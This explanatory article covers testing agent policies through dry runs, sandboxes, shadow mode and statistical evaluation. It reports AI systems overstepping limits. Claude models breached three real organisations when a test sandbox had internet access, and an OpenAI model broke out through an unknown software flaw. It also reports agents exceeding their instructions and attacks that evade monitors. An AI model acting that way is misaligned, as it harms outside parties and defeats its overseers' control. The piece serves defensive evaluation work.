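A test copy doesn't include everything that affects the live system. Its data are as old as the last copy, no warehouse staff or other agents change the orders during a test, and any connected service without a test version needs a stub. The most dangerous mistake is to copy too much. If the copied settings include the live address and key of the email service, the test system will email real customers about refunds that never happened. The shop should replace those settings and the customers' email addresses before first running the test system.

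The copy also needs a reset between runs, or the second run begins with order 17 already refunded. Resetting is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues had an agent make mistakes in a folder and then tried to restore the folder with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not resume correctly in any of 15 trials. A more thorough reset that also deleted leftover files worked in 12 trials and failed in the other three because Git does not restore all file permissions.

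A copy takes the most work to build and maintain, but it's worth it when an agent's later changes in a session depend on its earlier ones. A shop about to give a new agent its first access to refunds should have a copy.

### A model that invents the responses

Where no copy exists, a language model can simulate the tools. Gecko, a simulator built by Zhang and colleagues, needs only a description of each tool. When the agent calls a tool, fixed rules first check that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, and a language model checks whether the arguments make sense. The model then writes a plausible reply and updates a short summary of the task's state, such as "apples in cart: 2". The next reply must be consistent with that summary. At the end, a model compares the summary with a checklist derived from the user's request to judge whether the agent has completed the task.

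Zhang and colleagues built Gecko to improve agents. The agent first attempts a task in the simulator, with up to three retries in one of their two benchmarks, and a plan that succeeds there guides the attempt with real tools. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 54.2% to 60.7% and the stronger GPT-5.5's from 85.5% to 87.9%. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool calls, GPT-5.5 rose from 75.6% to 81.1%. Gecko's invented replies are therefore good enough to help an agent plan, but the paper does not test whether a policy would give the same verdicts in Gecko as in production.

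Its accuracy tests are more informative for a dry run. The rules caught every error of form, but the models caught only 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects a stock symbol. In the shop, a similar error might be entering a $620 refund as "620" in a payment service that counts in cents. A simulator that misses the error would report success, but the real customer would receive only $6.20.

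Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the judge tells successful attempts from failures. It recognised 96.7% of the successful attempts when the replies came from real tools and 91.3% when they were invented. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases, so it passed one failed attempt in eight. The rate for failures matters more to a shop that wants to know what its agent would do wrong, and better simulated tools would not have improved that rate. The shop should therefore have people review a sample of the sessions that the judge passed.

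Errors can also build up over a conversation. Zhang and colleagues expect this to stay limited in their own use, because the real tools run at the end of each turn and supply the correct state. A pure dry run lacks that correction, so a mistake in one reply can distort everything after it.

They advise against simulating tools that depend on a hidden or fast-changing database, such as an airline's reservations. For τ²-bench, they sent reads to the benchmark's own database and simulated only the tools that change something. That fixes the invented bookings, but if reads ignore the simulated changes, an agent that looks up order 17 after a simulated refund will find no refund. The gateway can prevent this by keeping a list of simulated changes and applying them to every result it reads from the real database.

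The expense and delay are moderate. On simple tasks, allowing three retries raised the average cost from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents and the time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds. Each of those tasks needed only one call, so a support conversation would cost more. A model is a poor choice for exact figures but a good one for early exploration, when a team has many tools and no copies of them, or wants to see how an agent reacts to odd replies.

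### The $620 refund in two simulations

Suppose a supervisor has approved the $620 refund for order 17, so the candidate rule allows it and the call reaches the stand-in. The shop had already repaid $150 of this order in April, by hand on the payment provider's website, and only the provider's records show that payment. The shop runs the session twice, once with a model inventing the replies and once in a copy that includes the provider's payment history.

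| Step | A model invents the replies | A copy with the payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes a $620 refund | The rule allows it | The rule allows it |
| Reply from the stand-in | Accepted | Rejected, only $470 left to refund |
| Agent's next step | Tells the customer that $620 is on its way | Proposes $470, which needs no approval |
| What the log shows | One refund of $620 | One failed call and one refund of $470 |

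The model had no information about the $150, so its reply was reasonable but wrong. In production the agent would have received the rejection, and the first simulation would not have shown the shop how the agent handles one. The shop's estimate of refunds paid would also be $150 too high.

The copy can be less accurate than a simulation with live lookups if its data is out of date. If the copy dated from Sunday and the customer had ordered this morning, a lookup of order 17 would fail in the copy but succeed in the simulation. When two methods give different results for the same session, someone should look for information that was available to only one of them.

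### Holding effects back until the whole task has been checked

Cordon keeps the agent's tools but delays their effects until the end of the task. File changes go into a private copy that the agent can read, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Messages, payments and other outside actions go into an *outbox*, a list of calls ready to send. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the whole task and either applies the file changes and sends the calls (*commit*) or discards both (*abort*).

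Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a task T as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here Cₜ stands for what the user wants, what the agent is authorised to do and what the policy permits at that moment. E is the set of outside effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. So Cordon may commit only if the task satisfies those constraints, no outside effect has left the outbox and the system can still undo every local change.

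This arrangement can catch violations that don't show up in any single call. Suppose the agent splits the $620 refund into two of $310. The candidate rule checks one call at a time and allows both. The outbox holds both refunds before any money moves, so a rule that adds up refunds for the same order could stop them, though the shop still has to write that rule.

To test the design, Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks in which an agent does something harmful over several steps, such as putting a secret from a log file into a message. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Versions of existing defences, each of which monitors only part of the task, stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon addresses, so the result shows that the mechanism works as intended but is weak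 evidence about attacks that nobody anticipated. All 45 tasks were harmful, so the test could not measure false denials. On two sets of ordinary tasks, Cordon did not lower the success rate, which was 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% in both cases on Terminal-Bench.

A team can turn this into a dry run by letting each task reach the final check, logging the result and always aborting. This leaves the release untested, which has its own difficulties. For example, if the system crashes while sending a refund, it must not send the refund again unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

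Other effects can't wait until the end. While a refund is held, the payment provider doesn't reply, so the agent doesn't learn about the $150 from April and can't give the customer the provider's reference number. The agent's messages in a support chat are outside effects too, and the customer can't respond to them if the gateway holds them until the conversation ends. The shop could treat each turn as a separate task, but then Cordon wouldn't check two $310 refunds from different turns together unless it also included the history in its check.

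Cordon also covers only the tools it can observe. If a plugin doesn't declare what it changes, Cordon either rejects the call or records that an effect may have escaped, and in the second case the run is no longer dry. Holding effects back therefore suits work that ends in a batch of changes, such as editing files, preparing refunds overnight or drafting emails for a supervisor to send.

### Checking that nothing gets out

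In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that tests it had assumed to be isolated were connected to the internet. In these tests, its Claude models carried out hacking exercises on simulated networks run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), says the prompt told each model it had no internet access, but the machines did have it. Neither company knew about the connection, which Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between them. In six test runs, the earliest in April, the models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

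The prompt made this more likely because it told the model it was offline, which gave the model a reason to treat a real system as part of the exercise. In one scenario, the fictional company shared its name with a real internet domain, and in two of four runs Claude wrongly concluded that the real company was part of the test. A different model stopped when it judged that the system it had reached was real. A dry run needs a barrier that works whether or not the model thinks the system is real.

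Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing the records of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breakout of its own, and halted its cybersecurity tests the same day. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company promised to monitor test transcripts more closely, improve its tools for investigating them and check its partners' infrastructure more strictly.

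Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the shop's simulation had an open connection and its agent misused it at that rate, a dry run of 10,000 sessions would pass without an incident about 65% of the time. The rate would be different for a support agent, and Anthropic's runs were not independent of one another, but the calculation shows why an uneventful run is weak evidence that the barrier holds and why the shop has to test the barrier directly.

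A check that the simulation can't change anything real can start with credentials. Before the run, an engineer lists every key and password that the agent's programs can read, including those in copied settings and databases, and replaces the live ones with test versions. The engineer then uses the remaining credentials to request a one-cent refund on a test order, which the payment provider should refuse. This check matters most where a system's own dry-run option requires real permissions, because the credentials there can make real changes and the shop depends on the gateway to add the dry-run parameter.

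The second barrier restricts network access. Chen and colleagues block all outbound traffic from the commands an agent runs, and if a tool needs a connection, they route it through a program that permits only listed addresses and logs each request. The shop can test such a block by setting up a small web server outside its network and trying to reach it from inside the simulation. The attempt should fail, and the server's log should be empty. The shop should repeat the test from every machine the agent can use, because in Anthropic's case the open connection was on the machines inside the exercise. Invented companies and websites should have addresses ending in ".test", which no real site can use.

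Next, the shop compares its real systems before and after the run. It can record the number of refunds and emails sent, the account balance and the quota used. Live customers change these figures during the run, so the shop has to subtract the changes made by calls that the production gateway logged in the same period. If the payment provider reports 290 new refunds and the gateway forwarded 289, someone must find the extra one. For files, the comparison should include permissions and files that the version-control system doesn't track, since Git missed both in the resets that Chen and colleagues tried.

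Decoys can reveal calls that take routes nobody thought of. The shop can plant a fake payment key among the agent's settings, or run a refund address that no legitimate program uses, and set an alarm on each. If either is used, a call has gone somewhere it shouldn't. A decoy that raises no alarm may be broken, so an engineer should trigger each one before and after the run and check that its alarm arrives.

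All of these tests look for connections and keys that someone left available by mistake. In the breakout that OpenAI disclosed, its models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, which a test of the settings would not have found. For agents capable of escaping this way, someone also has to watch the outbound traffic during the run and be able to stop it.

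## Counting what a dry run found

Suppose the shop runs the candidate rule in shadow mode for a week, and the rule would have denied 60 of the 2,000 refunds. The managers now know that enforcing the rule would have changed 60 decisions (the flip count). They don't know whether those changes would have been improvements, because the log doesn't record which refunds should have been denied.

In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for a system that the ride-hailing company Uber uses to check messages to and from its agents. They treat block rates, and disagreements between a shadow policy and the active one, as pointers to cases worth investigating. Neither is an error rate, because calculating one requires someone to label the cases.

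### Labels from people who don't see the verdict

A label is a reviewer's judgement of one call, made without reference to the policy's verdict. For a refund, the reviewer could ask whether, given everything in the file, the agent should have paid it without asking anyone. If not, the refund is a violation.

The question must not simply repeat the rule. A reviewer who checks whether the amount is above $500 and whether an approval is on record will agree with every verdict, which proves only that the engine applies the rule as written. Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, had this problem with an agent that matches the columns of medical datasets to a common format. They used fixed rules to produce their reference answers and warn that agreement with those answers shows consistency rather than correctness.

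Reviewers also shouldn't see the verdict before they decide. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 people sorted quotations from community discussions into themes, some of them with labels suggested by a language model. People largely adopted the suggestions, which didn't save them time, and the model's measured performance went up when the researchers scored it against the resulting labels. Themes leave more room for interpretation than refunds do, so the effect may be weaker in the shop, but it would still make the rule look better than it is.

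The shop can mix the 60 flagged refunds with unflagged ones, shuffle them and remove the verdicts. A reviewer who knows the rule may still guess the verdict from the amount, so the pile should include some large refunds that have an approval. Two people should label each refund independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

Approvals already in the database are a poor substitute for labels. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Although Anthropic used the result to argue for its own automatic check, and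 the testers weren't working on their own code, a supervisor's approval is still weak evidence that the shop owed the money.

A language model can do part of the labelling. At Uber, a stronger model judges each sampled conversation without access to the guardrail's decision. Cases where the two disagree go to independent review, along with a sample of those where they agree, because two models can make the same mistake.

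### Precision, recall and the false-denial rate

In the shop's week, the reviewers find that 48 of the 60 would-be denials were correct and 12 were false. These counts give three measures.

precision = correct denials ÷ all denials = 48 ÷ 60 = 80%

recall = correct denials ÷ all violations = 48 ÷ (48 + missed violations)

false-denial rate = false denials ÷ all legitimate refunds = 12 ÷ about 1,950 = 0.6%

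Precision and the false-denial rate are easy to confuse. One denial in five is wrong, yet the rule would deny only about one legitimate refund in 160. A manager who hears "20% errors" and one who hears "0.6% errors" may think they are discussing different rules. The rule never denies a refund of $500 or less, so all the wrong denials fall on larger refunds, where the error rate is higher than 0.6%. If 160 of the week's refunds were above $500, and all 48 violations found so far were among them, 112 of the large refunds were legitimate. The rule would have denied 12 of those, or 11%.

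The reviewers read all 60 denials, so the precision is exact for this week if the labels are right. It is much less certain as a forecast, because with 60 denials a standard 95% interval for the long-run precision runs from about 68% to 88%.

The false denials are worth reading one by one. If a supervisor had approved nine of the 12 by phone and nobody had recorded it, the rule's wording is fine and the shop should fix its record-keeping. With those approvals on record, precision would have been 48 out of 51, or 94%. The shop should confirm that figure on another week's refunds, because any correction made to fit nine known cases will handle those nine. Pal and colleagues therefore keep the examples that prompt a change separate from the ones that test it, with related conversations and near-duplicates on the same side of the split.

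Recall is harder to measure because it depends on violations that the rule didn't flag. If reviewers read only the 60 flagged refunds, they will find no missed violations and may conclude that recall is 100%. Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that men usually have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test exceeds a threshold, so little is known about cancer in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive cases makes a test appear to find a larger share of the disease than it does.

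### When a sample contains no violations

The shop's reviewers therefore also label 300 refunds, picked at random from the 1,940 that the rule did not flag, and find no violations. The simplest estimate is that the rule missed no violations.

Each sampled refund represents about 6.5 unflagged ones, so a single violation in the sample would have lowered the estimated recall from 100% to 88%, and two would have lowered it to 79%. Medical researchers have methods to correct for unchecked cases, but in the prostate-cancer paper's simulations these were inadequate when there were few false negatives, as at the shop.

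A more useful question is how many violations could be among the 1,940 refunds without the sample catching one. If a share p of them are violations, a randomly picked refund is legitimate with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks are all legitimate with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. By convention, the limit is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

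(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the *rule of three*, if a random sample of n cases contains no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. For 300 clean refunds the bound is 1%, and at that rate the chance of drawing 300 clean refunds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. One percent of the 1,940 unflagged refunds is about 19, so with 48 violations caught, recall may be as low as 48 ÷ (48 + 19.4), or about 71%. The evidence is consistent with a rule that catches every violation or one that misses more than a quarter of them.

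For a stricter limit with 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. The formula assumes the pool is much larger than the sample, but the shop has read about 15% of its pool. An exact calculation for this one week gives at most 17 missed violations and a recall of at least 74%. The 1% limit is better for a forecast, as long as later weeks resemble this one.

Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a study reports no events, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The same caution applies to refunds. If a customer falsely claimed an item was broken and the file contains no photo, a reviewer will label the refund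 legitimate, and a larger sample won't correct that error.

The shop could also look where violations are more likely, for example at orders with two refunds just below the refund limit. Suppose there are 140 such refunds and five are violations. A random sample of 300 would have missed all five about 43% of the time, so the targeted search is a better way to find a gap in the rule. But it can't replace the random sample. If the reviewers had used 140 of their 300 labels on it, they would have had only 160 for the other 1,800 refunds, and the upper limit on the violation rate among those would have risen to almost 2%. It's best to do both and report the results separately.

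### Refunds from the same conversation

The derivation multiplies the probabilities of n picks, which is valid only if the picks are independent. Refunds from one conversation usually aren't independent, because a customer who talks the agent into one improper refund may well get another.

If the reviewers pick individual refunds at random from the whole week's list, the limit still holds for that week. It can be too low if they pick conversations instead, which they may be tempted to do because they have to read the conversation anyway. Suppose they pick 100 conversations with three refunds each, and the refunds in any one conversation are either all legitimate or all violations. They then have 100 independent observations instead of 300, so the limit rises to 3%, or about 58 refunds, and the lowest plausible recall falls from 71% to 45%.

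Refunds in the same conversation are usually only partly alike. A common approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of refunds per conversation and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With three refunds per conversation and ρ at 0.5, the 300 refunds count as 150 independent ones, and the limit is 2%. Forecasts have a similar problem even if the sample was random, because one gang of fraudsters or one faulty product can cause many refunds one week and none the next.

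Published tests differ in how they handle related cases. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which tests a check for tools whose interfaces have changed, has 900 records but cautions that they repeat 45 constructed cases. If no errors occurred, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.33% for 900 independent calls, but at nearly 7% for 45. Only ten of its examples are safe, too few to measure rare false denials. A check that allowed all ten could still have a false-denial rate of up to 26% (calculated with the exact equation, because the rule of three is inaccurate for such small samples). *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) also notes that its 160 test inputs come from 40 scenarios. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues account for the relatedness in their calculations, computing their intervals over 16 families of related files rather than over the agent's 230 decisions.

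### Choosing the week

Statistical limits apply only to the kind of traffic in the sample. For example, the shop might settle disputed orders on the last day of each month. Staff would then ask the agent to issue a batch of large refunds that the finance department had approved on paper. A dry run from the 8th to the 14th would include none of these refunds. If the shop then enforced the rule on the 20th, the first batch would fail ten days later.

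AWS recommends collecting scores over a representative window of "days or weeks". The length should depend on the rarest task the shop cares about. If a task comes up at random about once every four weeks, a one-week run has a 78% chance of missing it and a four-week run has a 37% chance. By the same rule of three, the window has to be three times the average gap, or about 12 weeks, to bring that chance down to 5%.

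Waiting isn't always necessary. If a task has a known date, such as the month-end batch or a holiday sale, the shop can replay it from last month's or last year's records, or start the dry run a few days before it. The shop can also list the agent's tasks and count how often each appeared in the log. If a task never appeared, the dry run provides no evidence about the rule's effect on it. Even a longer run may produce no denials to review. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a monitoring program ran in shadow mode for 26 days without firing once.

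### Why attacks need their own test

Ordinary traffic provides little evidence about attacks, however long the window. There may have been no attacks that week, which would leave recall on attacks undefined (zero divided by zero). An attacker also chooses requests that the rule handles badly. A customer who learns about the $500 limit can ask for two refunds of $310, and the candidate rule will allow both every time. Finding no such case among last week's refunds doesn't reduce the risk much, because the trick would still work next week.

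To measure this, the shop has to write attacks or hire someone to write them, and run them in a simulation where no money moves. In a test by Pal and colleagues, a list of forbidden requests caught 87.2% of the attacks but only 14.5% of harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking agent to book a flight. Overall recall for such a list depends mostly on how many of each type the testers include, so the shop should report recall separately for each type.

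Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company used three datasets to test the automatic check on its programming agent's actions:

| Dataset | Size | Error measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls by employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| Real cases where the agent overstepped its instructions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 5.7% |

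The check missed real cases at about three times the rate it missed synthetic ones. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on real cases "the honest number", although with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the company had tested only synthetic attacks, the check would have looked much safer than it was.

Precision also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a check catches 80% of attacks and wrongly denies 1% of legitimate calls. In a test set of 100 attacks and 100 legitimate calls, it makes 80 correct denials and one false one, so its precision is 99%. Among the shop's 40,000 weekly calls there might be 40 attacks. The check then makes 32 correct denials and 400 false ones, and its precision falls to 7% because legitimate calls are a much larger share of the total. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) gives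 a similar warning about its own guardrail, whose precision of 73% and recall of 69% were measured on a deliberately difficult test set.

### When two systems agree on 99.47% of calls

In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) report a shadow deployment in which they ran their policy gate, Nous, beside an existing rule-based system for more than 11 days. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. In Zhang and Jiang's judgment, Nous correctly flagged 157 calls that the old rules had let through. It also wrongly flagged four legitimate calls.

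Nearly any two systems will reach an agreement rate of 99.47% if almost all calls are harmless. In the shop, a rule that never denies anything would be useless, yet it would agree with the candidate rule on 39,940 of the 40,000 weekly calls, or 99.85%. The shop would learn more from leaving out the calls that both rules allow and counting how many of the rest both deny. Zhang and Jiang don't report how many calls the old rules denied, so readers can't do this for Nous.

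The 157 detections and the four false denials add up to 161 calls, which account for the entire 0.53% of disagreement. The old rules allowed all of these calls, and Nous would have denied them. A good detection and a false denial therefore look identical in the log and can be told apart only through the review. That review has serious weaknesses, which Zhang and Jiang acknowledge. The system's developer did it alone, knew Nous's verdict on each call and checked only a sample of the 157. The cases were also hard to tell apart because most of the sampled detections, and all four false denials, involved an agent that read something and then sent it to someone, so the label depended on whether the recipient was entitled to it.

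If an independent reviewer had found that 20 of the 157 recipients were entitled to what they received, the number of false denials would have risen from four to 24, but the agreement rate would still have been 99.47%.

The report contains no review of the calls that both systems allowed, so these figures also don't show how many calls both should have blocked. Planted attacks suggest that the number might not be small. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, Zhang and Jiang found that Nous blocked only four of 27 attacks. Nous's rules were written for other tools, so the benchmark doesn't give the miss rate in that deployment either, but it does show that a system can agree almost perfectly with its predecessor and still stop few attacks.

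### Choosing a threshold

The refund rule returns only allow or deny, but other checks return a score, and the shop has to choose the score at which the gateway starts denying calls. Suppose a model scores each refund from 0 to 1 for signs that the shop shouldn't pay it, and the shop logs the scores for a week without acting on them. The scores and counts in this table are invented.

| Deny from a score of | Refunds denied | Correct denials | False denials | Missed violations | Precision | Recall |
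|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 33 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 47 | 23 | 13 | 67% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 57 | 143 | 3 | 29% | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 20 more violations and causes 20 more false denials. This is worthwhile if a missed violation harms the shop more than a false denial does, which is probably the case. Lowering it further to 0.5 catches another 10 violations but causes another 120 false denials, so it is worthwhile only if a missed violation does more than 12 times as much harm as a false denial. The managers have to supply that ratio because it can't be calculated from the scores or the labels.

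The shop doesn't have to label all 2,000 refunds to fill in such a table. Suppose reviewers label all 70 refunds with scores of 0.7 or more, half of the 130 between 0.5 and 0.7, and 600 of the 1,800 below 0.5. If they find five violations in the middle group and one in the lowest, they count the five as ten and the one as three. The 95% recall in the last row thus depends heavily on a single refund. With only one violation found in 600 labels, the lowest group could plausibly contain 12, which would lower recall to about 83%.

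For teams without labelled data, AWS suggests sampling calls with scores from 0 to 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0.8 to 1.0. This omits scores from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 0.8. A team choosing between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 needs labels for the calls between those values, because only their verdicts would change. It's better to sample every range, and most heavily around the thresholds under consideration.

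Real data from Anthropic's check on its programming agent illustrate the trade-off. A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the real cases in which the agent overstepped. The same model then checks every flagged action again, reasoning step by step before it decides. This second check lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of oversteps missed to 17%. Anthropic accepts this trade-off for users who would otherwise run the agent without any checks, but advises against using the system to replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

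The shop can also use two thresholds. With the invented scores, it could deny the 30 refunds at 0.9 or above and send the 170 between 0.5 and 0.9 to a supervisor. A false alarm in that middle range takes the supervisor a few minutes and briefly delays the customer, so the shop can tolerate more of them. But only 30 of the 170 would be violations, and a supervisor who approves most requests may stop reading them closely, as Anthropic's testers did.

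## Estimating how agents respond once denials are real

No call was actually refused in the conversations that produced the shop's 60 would-be denials. Under enforcement, the agent might have responded to a refusal by repeating the call, asking a supervisor, apologising or giving up, and the log can't show which.

The uncertainty comes from how a real denial changes the calls and facts that come after it. The rule itself returns the same verdict in shadow mode, in replay and under enforcement, as long as the call and the facts are the same.

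### The same calls get the same verdicts

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a checker called Sentinel. It looks for violations that an agent can't recognise from its own context, such as sharing a folder in which one file is restricted to the HR department. Sentinel has access to the files' restrictions and the recipients' roles, and it keeps a list of every document the agent has read in the session. Wu and Gong ran it on 1,134 recorded sessions, once after the fact and once in a simulation of live checking. The two runs gave the same verdict on all 2,975 tool calls.

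Sentinel is a fixed calculation on the call and the session so far, so the two runs could have differed only through a programming error or information leaked from later steps. This check is still worth running on any policy engine, because a replay can pick up approvals that a supervisor recorded after the refund.

The agreement doesn't show how a session would go with Sentinel switched on, because both runs used calls that the agents had made freely, and no agent received a refusal. Wu and Gong claim the equivalence only for detection.

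In one of their examples, an agent reads a partner overview, which it may share, and a confidential quarterly report, and then emails a summary of both to an outside partner. Sentinel blocks the email. If the block were enforced, the agent might reasonably send the overview alone. Sentinel's published rules would block that email too, because they count every document read in the session towards every later email. The second block would be a false denial, but it does not appear in the recording because the agent had no reason to send a second email.

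The shop's spending cap had the same problem. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine in which each verdict depends on the agent's earlier calls and their results, so any policy in that engine can have the problem too.

### Counting up to the first would-be denial

A shadow log can be used to predict enforcement only up to and including the first call in each session that the rule would deny. If the same session ran in shadow mode and under enforcement, with the same customer and agent, the gateway would forward every call in both until the rule fired. The agent would see the same results and have no reason to act differently, so the first call that the rule would deny would also be the same. After that call, the sessions would diverge because the agent would read "paid" in shadow mode and "denied" under enforcement.

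In the shop's week, the 60 would-be denials fall in 40 sessions: 25 sessions have one, ten have two and five have three. So 20 of the 60 follow an action that enforcement would have stopped. The log supports the claim that enforcement would have refused something in 40 of the 10,000 sessions and left the other 9,960 alone, but not that it would have produced 60 denials. There would have been only 40 if no agent had proposed another forbidden refund after a refusal, and 120 if every agent had repeated its first refused call twice and then stopped.

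The precision of 80% has the same problem. Customers who get several large unapproved refunds in one conversation are probably more likely to be cheating, so the later denials may be more accurate than the first ones. If 30 of the 40 first denials and 18 of the 20 later ones were correct, the precision that carries over to enforcement is that of the first denials, 75%.

The first-denial rule holds only if sessions do not affect one another, for instance through a shared cap. The agent's instructions must also stay the same, because an agent told about the limit may act differently before its first denial. Even then, the rule holds only on average, because language models' output is partly random.

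In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran agents from the same starting point with and without a guard on their tool calls. The model always picked its most likely next word, which should remove the randomness. 82.8% of the pairs matched exactly up to the first call that the guard would stop, and the rest diverged before the guard had denied anything. Such differences largely cancel out over thousands of sessions, but they make a claim about what one particular customer would have experienced much weaker.

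A count of first denials can indicate that enforcement will have a large effect, but nobody can calculate the size of the effect from it. In the same test, the guard let agents read data but not change anything. Of the 1,862 sessions of harmless tasks recorded without the guard, 1,419 (76%) contained a call that it would have stopped. With the guard on, success on harmless tasks in the same six areas fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

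### When an accurate warning does harm

Intervening at the right moment can still make the outcome worse. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studies a critic, a small language model that follows an agent's work and predicts whether the agent will fail its task. When the predicted chance of failure exceeds 60%, the system either leaves the agent's last action in place and adds a warning, or undoes the action and lets the agent try again (*rollback*), which is closer to a denial.

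The critic predicted failures well on tasks it had not seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.94. This means that if one failed task and one successful task are picked at random, there is a 94% probability that the critic rates the failed one as riskier. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect critic would score 1.

Vasudev and colleagues measure the effect of intervening by running each task with and without the critic and sorting the results into four groups. The counts below come from one run of Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several articles.

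| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | A = 35 | C = 7 (*recoveries*) |
| **Succeeds without it** | B = 11 (*disruptions*) | D = 47 |

Three rates summarise the table, where N is the number of tasks:

p = (A + C) ÷ N = 42 ÷ 100 = 0.42, the failure rate without intervention

r = C ÷ (A + C) = 7 ÷ 42 = 0.17, the share of failures that the intervention rescues

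d = B ÷ (B + D) = 11 ÷ 58 = 0.19, the share of successes that it spoils

Intervening adds C successes and removes B, so the success rate changes by (C − B) ÷ N. Since C = N·p·r and B = N·(1 − p)·d,

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Here that is 0.07 − 0.11, a loss of four points. Setting the change to zero and solving for p gives the failure rate at which intervening breaks even:

p* = d ÷ (r + d)

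In this run p* is 0.53. The agent fails only 42% of the time, which is below that threshold, so intervening would lose too many successes to be worthwhile. The critic's accuracy is not a term in the formula. It affects r and d because it helps determine when the system intervenes, but they also depend on what the agent does afterwards.

Vasudev and colleagues tested rollback and warning, each with and without a correction for overconfident predictions, on three models and three benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks such as web research, and ALFWorld simulates household chores. The table gives the success rate without intervention, the rate with the best of the four variants, and the change in percentage points.

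| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% (−2.3) | 70.3% → 70.3% (0.0) | 64.0% → 38.5% (−25.5) |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% (−4.4) | 34.4% → 31.1% (−3.3) | 46.7% → 16.7% (−30.0) |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% (+2.8) | 14.7% → 15.8% (+1.1) | 16.1% → 16.6% (+0.5) |

On HotPotQA, all the disruptions came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one case, the agent knew at once which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. After the critic intervened, the agent began to search, which triggered further interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

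A better critic would not have helped much. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the success rate was 57% with no interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted, and 49% when the same number of interruptions came at random. Even a perfect critic, which intervened only on tasks that the agent was going to fail, would have raised success by four to eight percentage points, depending on the model.

The evidence is stronger for the harm than for the gain. The best gain, 2.8 points, had a p-value of 0.014, but it was the best of four variants, and multiplying by four to correct for that gives 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as a sign of direction, not a precise estimate. Their published totals of recoveries and disruptions are also hard to reconcile with the success rates, which are the safer evidence. For Qwen-3-8B they list 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA, which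 would be a net gain, but every variant lowered the model's success rate on both benchmarks.

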